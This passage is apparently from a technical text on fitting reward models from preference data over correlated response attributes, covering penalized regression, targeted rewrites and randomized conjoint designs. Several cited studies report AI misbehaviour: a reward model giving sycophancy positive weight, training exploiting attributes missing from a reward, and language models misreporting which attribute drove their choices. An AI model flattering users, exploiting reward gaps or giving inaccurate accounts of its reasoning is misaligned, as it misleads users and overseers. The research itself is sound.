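Unpenalized weights on 89 overlapping items can easily have the wrong sign. For one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, the fit gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. Gaebler and colleagues treat this as an unintended incentive in the model's preferences, which fits earlier findings, but overlap with other items could also contribute. They also fitted a version that required nonnegative weights on desirable behaviours and nonpositive weights on undesirable ones, exempting only the two items on political argument. Their editing experiments gave similar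 results with this version.

(Sign constraints can also set weights to exactly zero. In that case, a zero means that the fit would have preferred a sign the constraint didn't allow.)

Their edits changed small groups of related weights together. To make a model more conservative, they raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the one on liberal argument by the same amount. The helpfulness edit raised four weights, and the sycophancy edit penalized both shifting towards the user's opinion and shifting away from it. After each edit, they selected the highest-scoring response to each training prompt from a fixed pool and trained the language model on those responses.

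The edits mostly worked as intended. All three models moved in the chosen political direction, including on seven groups of topics absent from training. Penalizing sycophancy made a model's rating of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like it. Raising helpfulness also made responses to harmful requests more harmful, an expected trade-off. Political edits had little effect on harmfulness, but the helpfulness edit shifted some models towards liberal answers, especially the version of Gemma that had been made strongly conservative.

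This is encouraging evidence that people can usefully edit a reward with a broad list of attributes. It doesn't show that all 89 attributes were necessary, because Gaebler and colleagues didn't make the same edits to a sparse version. They tested only a few of the 89, and the fixed pools limited how far training could exploit gaps in the list. They also requested responses with specific properties, such as a brief argument for one political side and a strong one for the other, so the pools contained useful variation that ordinary sampling might not produce. They warn that any behaviour missing from the list could still become a proxy that training exploits.

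In one experiment, a missing attribute was an advantage. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels so that they increasingly favoured stereotypical jobs for men and women. Language models trained with neural reward models learned this bias, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric could measure whether a response treated people differently by gender, but not which gender it favoured, so the reward had no direct way to learn the stereotype. A developer may sometimes want a reward that is unfaithful to the judgments behind it, and then it matters which attributes are left out. An L1 penalty selects them by what the remaining attributes can predict.

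### When it doesn't matter which attribute stays

When the lasso is used only for prediction, as it is by most people, its choice among correlated attributes is often harmless. Cameron (2019), in *Machine Learning in Economics*, tells students that the lasso doesn't pick the correct variables but gets the prediction right, especially when the variables are correlated. A developer who only ranks new responses from the same system to similar prompts can use detail in place of completeness and lose almost no accuracy.

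Finding particular preference pairs doesn't require knowing people's true reasons either. Movva and colleagues used their refusal feature to find LMArena pairs in which users had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and reversed the labels on 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, with no clear loss elsewhere. The feature only had to locate the right pairs, so it would have been just as useful if users had disliked the refusals for another reason, such as their tone.

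The choice is also harmless when the attributes are true synonyms. If "detail level" and "elaboration" are two names for one property, their correlation will stay close to 1 however the responses change, so a reward based on either will keep working. A high correlation in the existing data isn't enough to show that two attributes are synonyms. A better test is to try writing a response that has much more of one and no more of the other. That would be hard for detail level and elaboration but easy for detail and correctness, even if those two have a correlation of 0.9 in the existing data.

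## Separating correlated attributes by changing the responses

When two attributes are correlated, the L1 penalty tends to give one of them all the weight, and ridge tends to split the weight equally. Neither penalty depends on which responses people chose, so neither adds evidence about which attribute people responded to. That evidence has to come from the preference pairs, and pairs in which the two attributes rise and fall together contain very little of it.

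### What correlated pairs are worth

In a linear regression on two standardized attributes with correlation ρ, the variance of each unpenalized weight is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_j)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho^2)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $n$ is the number of pairs. (The factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$ is the variance inflation factor.) With ρ = 0.9, 500 pairs give 500 × 0.19 = 95, so they reveal as much about the two separate weights as 95 pairs with uncorrelated attributes. Matching 500 uncorrelated pairs would take about 2,600 pairs of the same kind. This is approximately true of a Bradley–Terry fit too, as long as few choices are near-certain.

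Because detail and completeness are correlated, the 500 pairs are as informative as $n(1+\rho)$ = 950 uncorrelated pairs for estimating the sum of the two weights, but only as informative as $n(1-\rho)$ = 50 for estimating the difference between them. An analyst can therefore learn how much the two attributes matter together, but not much about which of them matters.

### Choosing pairs in which the attributes disagree

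Developers can usually generate many more pairs than annotators can compare. They can have a judge score all the pairs, then send annotators those in which one response is more detailed and the other more complete. If the differences in detail and completeness are normally distributed with ρ = 0.9, about 14% of pairs meet this condition.

Choosing pairs by sign alone works less well than one might expect. The table compares ways of choosing 500 pairs, and its last two columns give the number of uncorrelated pairs each set is equivalent to.

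| How the developer chooses 500 pairs | Pairs to score | Correlation | Worth for each weight | Worth for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 500 | 0.90 | 95 | 50 |
| Opposite signs on the two attributes | 3,500 | −0.51 | 48 | 98 |
| The tenth with the largest gap between the two differences | 5,000 | 0.62 | 360 | 220 |

When the two differences have opposite signs, both tend to be small, so each choice contains little information about either attribute. Selecting pairs with large gaps works much better, even though the attributes remain fairly correlated. Selecting pairs this way doesn't bias the weights if the model is otherwise right, because it depends only on the scores, not the choices.

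However, a large gap may just be a scoring mistake. In an earlier example, random scoring error made up 2% of the variance in the detail differences and 15% of the variance in the completeness differences. At an observed correlation of 0.9, that error would account for 0.17 of the 0.20 variance in the gap, so the developer would mostly be selecting pairs that the judge had misscored. The developer could expose this by scoring the selected pairs again and fitting the model only to the new scores. In the example, the new gaps would average only about 15% of the original ones.

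### Rewriting one attribute at a time

A developer can make a suitable pair, instead of searching for one, by asking a language model to change a single attribute of a response. Jiang and colleagues developed an early version of this method for reward models, to explain why a model scored one response above another. GPT-4o finds the words relevant to one of 15 attributes, then edits the text around them to make the winning response worse on that attribute or the losing response better. If the edit reverses the reward model's preference, the attribute counts as strongly relevant to that comparison.

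They tested this on three small open reward models, with 150 comparisons from each of three datasets, and measured how often at least one edit to the winner and at least one edit to the loser reversed the preference. This happened for 69% of comparisons in a dataset about harmlessness, 80% in one about helpfulness and 33% in HelpSteer2. The best alternative method reached 26%, 21% and 4%, partly because it didn't deliberately push each response against the original preference.

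A separate analysis counted how often each attribute's edit reversed a preference. On the harmlessness data, one model was more sensitive than the other two to edits that made winning responses more harmful, less sensitive or less neutral, or that made them answer questions they had avoided. Only that model had been trained on the dataset, which is decent evidence that the method detects something real. The same model also showed less welcome behaviour in a conversation about betting on dog fights, where it gave a refusal a higher reward after GPT-4o rewrote the response to be disrespectful.

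These reversal rates aren't weights, because they also depend on how large each edit is and how close the two original rewards were. If an edit aimed at harmlessness or sensitivity changes both, the rates also can't separate the two.

### When a rewrite changes something else

The main objection to this approach is that rewriting a response to change one attribute often changes others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one example the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

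They rewrite the response a second time to restore the attribute's original value, then compare the two rewrites. In the example, the second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typos, and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, as it should be. Across the dataset, the estimate stayed near zero as they added more typos, while estimates from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

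Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the reward independently of the target attribute. The first assumption is plausible for typos, which GPT-4o nearly always fixes, but much less plausible for length when the target is detail. Adding detail lengthens a response and removing detail shortens it, so the two rewrites still differ in length. Double rewriting therefore removes the effects of a rewriter's general habits but doesn't separate attributes that change together.

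In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose explanations for a reward model's preference, such as "uses bullet points", and test each one in both directions. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour to the losing response raises its reward and removing it from the winning response lowers that response's reward. Between 38% and 48% of the trained model's explanations passed, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o without this training and 19–23% for the method of Jiang and colleagues.

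Passing in both directions still doesn't prove that only one thing changed. One example tests the effect of answering directly, using the question of why cattle can fly. The losing response was confused and mentioned cattle having wings. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The addition made the response more direct, but it also gave a clear correct answer. Removing a direct opening from the other response, which stayed factually correct, lowered the reward by only 1.3.

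To check the rewrites, He and colleagues had two language models rate how well each edit changed the target behaviour and preserved everything else. Rewrites for 50 response pairs averaged between 9.2 and 9.6 out of 10, while untargeted edits averaged between 1.8 and 4.2. These ratings suggest that the rewrites were not careless, but a single overall rating could easily miss a small, consistent change in a correlated attribute. Scoring every attribute before and after each rewrite and reporting the average change in each would be more informative.

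Those scores also show how informative the rewritten pairs are. Suppose half of the rewrites target detail and half target completeness, and each changes its target by one standard deviation of the natural differences. If nothing else changes, 500 such pairs are as informative as 250 uncorrelated pairs for estimating the difference between the weights. If each rewrite also changes the other attribute by a fifth as much, the equivalent is 160 pairs. If it changes the other attribute by half as much, the equivalent is about 63, hardly more than the 50 from natural pairs. Doubling the size of the edits quadruples these figures. The fit should use the measured changes in both attributes, including any change in the untargeted one.

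### Rewrites that train only the scorers

Rewritten pairs improve the weights only if someone chooses between the rewritten responses. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) instead uses them to train a small scorer for each of 19 attributes, including formality, humour, empathy and values such as tradition. To create the pairs, the researchers prompted Llama 3 405B, a large open language model, to write versions of Reddit comments with different levels of one attribute while keeping the meaning and the other attributes roughly constant.

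This could reduce the halo effect in the scores, because each scorer learns from texts that should differ in only one respect. But the preference model then learns how much each attribute matters from votes on ordinary Reddit comments, in which the attributes are still correlated even when they are measured more cleanly.

Across 45 Reddit communities, prediction accuracy was 83.7% without attributes, 84.5% with nine attributes of style and social manner, 84.4% with ten attributes of cultural values, and 84.9% with all 19. Each list alone provides more than half of the full improvement, so the two probably overlap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly validate the learned attributes with human annotations.

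### Randomizing the attributes

A conjoint experiment removes the correlation between attributes by design. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the researcher sets every attribute of each profile at random and people choose between profiles, such as two political candidates. If the draws are independent, a candidate's education has no systematic relationship with party or region, so the researcher can estimate the effect of each attribute separately.

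Fifteen attributes with two levels each give 32,768 possible profiles, so researchers usually select a subset in which the attributes are nearly uncorrelated, as Brauner (2026) explains in *From Prompts to Preferences*. Brauner's survey platform allows at most six attributes, because people tire and more attributes require a larger sample. Language models don't tire, so *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) could use every combination of its chosen attribute levels to study how a model assesses freelancers.

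An experiment that changes the responses can also provide evidence that an attribute has no effect, which a zero weight from an L1 fit can't. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) studies language models' hotel choices. It accepts a claim of no effect only if a test shows that the effect on a hotel's probability of being chosen is smaller than 1.5 percentage points, so a nonsignificant result alone isn't enough.

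Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, apply a randomized design to a question close to the one here: can a simple model of attribute differences recover what drove a choice? They described pairs of drugs, policies or software products using four attributes, each set to low, medium or high. They kept only pairs in which each option was better on something. (If they drew the levels uniformly, this rule would give any two attribute differences a correlation of about −0.19, which is small enough to cause little trouble.)

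Each topic had 400 training problems and 100 test problems. Every problem appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and which option came first. Each language model answered each version three times. An unpenalized logistic regression on the four attribute differences predicted 80.4% of choices on the test problems, averaged over eight model settings. Giving all the attributes equal weight was 11% less accurate.

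The language models also said which attribute mattered most to each choice. Their answer matched the attribute with the largest fitted contribution only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches were more common when the top two contributions were close (42% of cases) than when they were far apart (11%).

To test whether the fitted weights or the language models' own explanations better identified what drove the choices, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the two disagreed and removed one attribute from the description. Removing the attribute with the largest fitted contribution changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the language model named changed it in 36.0%, so the fitted weights were more faithful in this sense. When one of the four attributes was irrelevant (the thickness of a label's border or the symmetry of the packaging), the regression identified it as the main driver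 in under 2% of cases.

These were language models reading short lists of labelled attributes, which is much easier to control than people reading full responses. To get closer to full responses, Brauner's platform has a language model turn each profile into a few sentences. But a text written to be "high in detail, low in completeness" may not turn out that way, so a judge would have to score it afterwards, as with a rewrite. Random combinations of attributes can also be unlike anything a chat system would normally produce. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* explicitly accepts this limitation and aims to isolate effects, not to represent real applicants.

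### Asking people which attribute mattered

Another option is to ask people which features matter to them. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had people choose between two mushrooms described by six features and also say which features were important. They assumed that any feature a person didn't mention was irrelevant, so they could swap its values between the two mushrooms and keep the same recorded choice. This gave them extra pairs without collecting more comparisons. If the mushrooms differ on four unmentioned features, swapping those values can produce up to 15 additional pairs.

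If a person chose the more detailed and complete response and mentioned only detail, swapping completeness between the responses would produce a pair in which the two attributes disagree. Such pairs would break the correlation immediately. But the preference recorded for each new pair is inferred from the person's explanation, not from a new choice. If the explanation is wrong, the recorded preference is wrong too, and collecting more pairs this way will reinforce the same mistake in the fitted model.

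The experiments support the method only when people know the reward. In the study with 36 participants, Peng and colleagues gave people the scoring rules for the mushrooms and taught them to calculate the scores. Asking for descriptions helped the reward model learn from fewer comparisons, without a significant increase in time or frustration, though with 12 people per group, the study could have detected only a large increase. This shows that people can communicate a rule they know, which is easier than working out why they liked something. Peng and colleagues also note that swapping features may be difficult in text.

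People's accounts of what they value are informative, but they can miss important attributes. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that response length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature they measured, although the survey of people's priorities had not asked about it. After adjusting for the other features, a response one standard deviation longer received about 5.6 more points out of 100.

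Participants who asked for shorter responses in open comments from their other conversations gave length less weight, and this held when Chen and colleagues used only earlier conversations. Stated priorities on the survey didn't predict the length weight. An open question therefore seems a good way to find candidate attributes, which the developer can then vary in new pairs of responses to see whether people's choices change.

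### Attributes that no one can vary separately

When every rewrite that changes one attribute changes the other by nearly as much, it makes sense to report the two as one attribute.

A high correlation alone doesn't justify combining two attributes. *APM* (2026), which evaluates how well language models adapt their style to users, groups correlated attributes into components. One component combines "verbose" and "wall-of-text" with "terse" and "simple language", which have the opposite sign. Verbose and terse are nearly opposite ends of one scale, so they belong together. But a long response can easily use simple language, so combining length and simplicity would hide a distinction that people might care about. It therefore makes sense to try several rewriters and instructions before combining two attributes.

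Correlated data are good for estimating a combined weight. In the running example with 500 pairs, the unpenalized weights on detail and completeness sum to 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.04. They differ by 0.20, with a standard error nearly as large as the difference itself. A developer could report a single weight for "detail and completeness" with some confidence, and add that the data don't show how to divide it.
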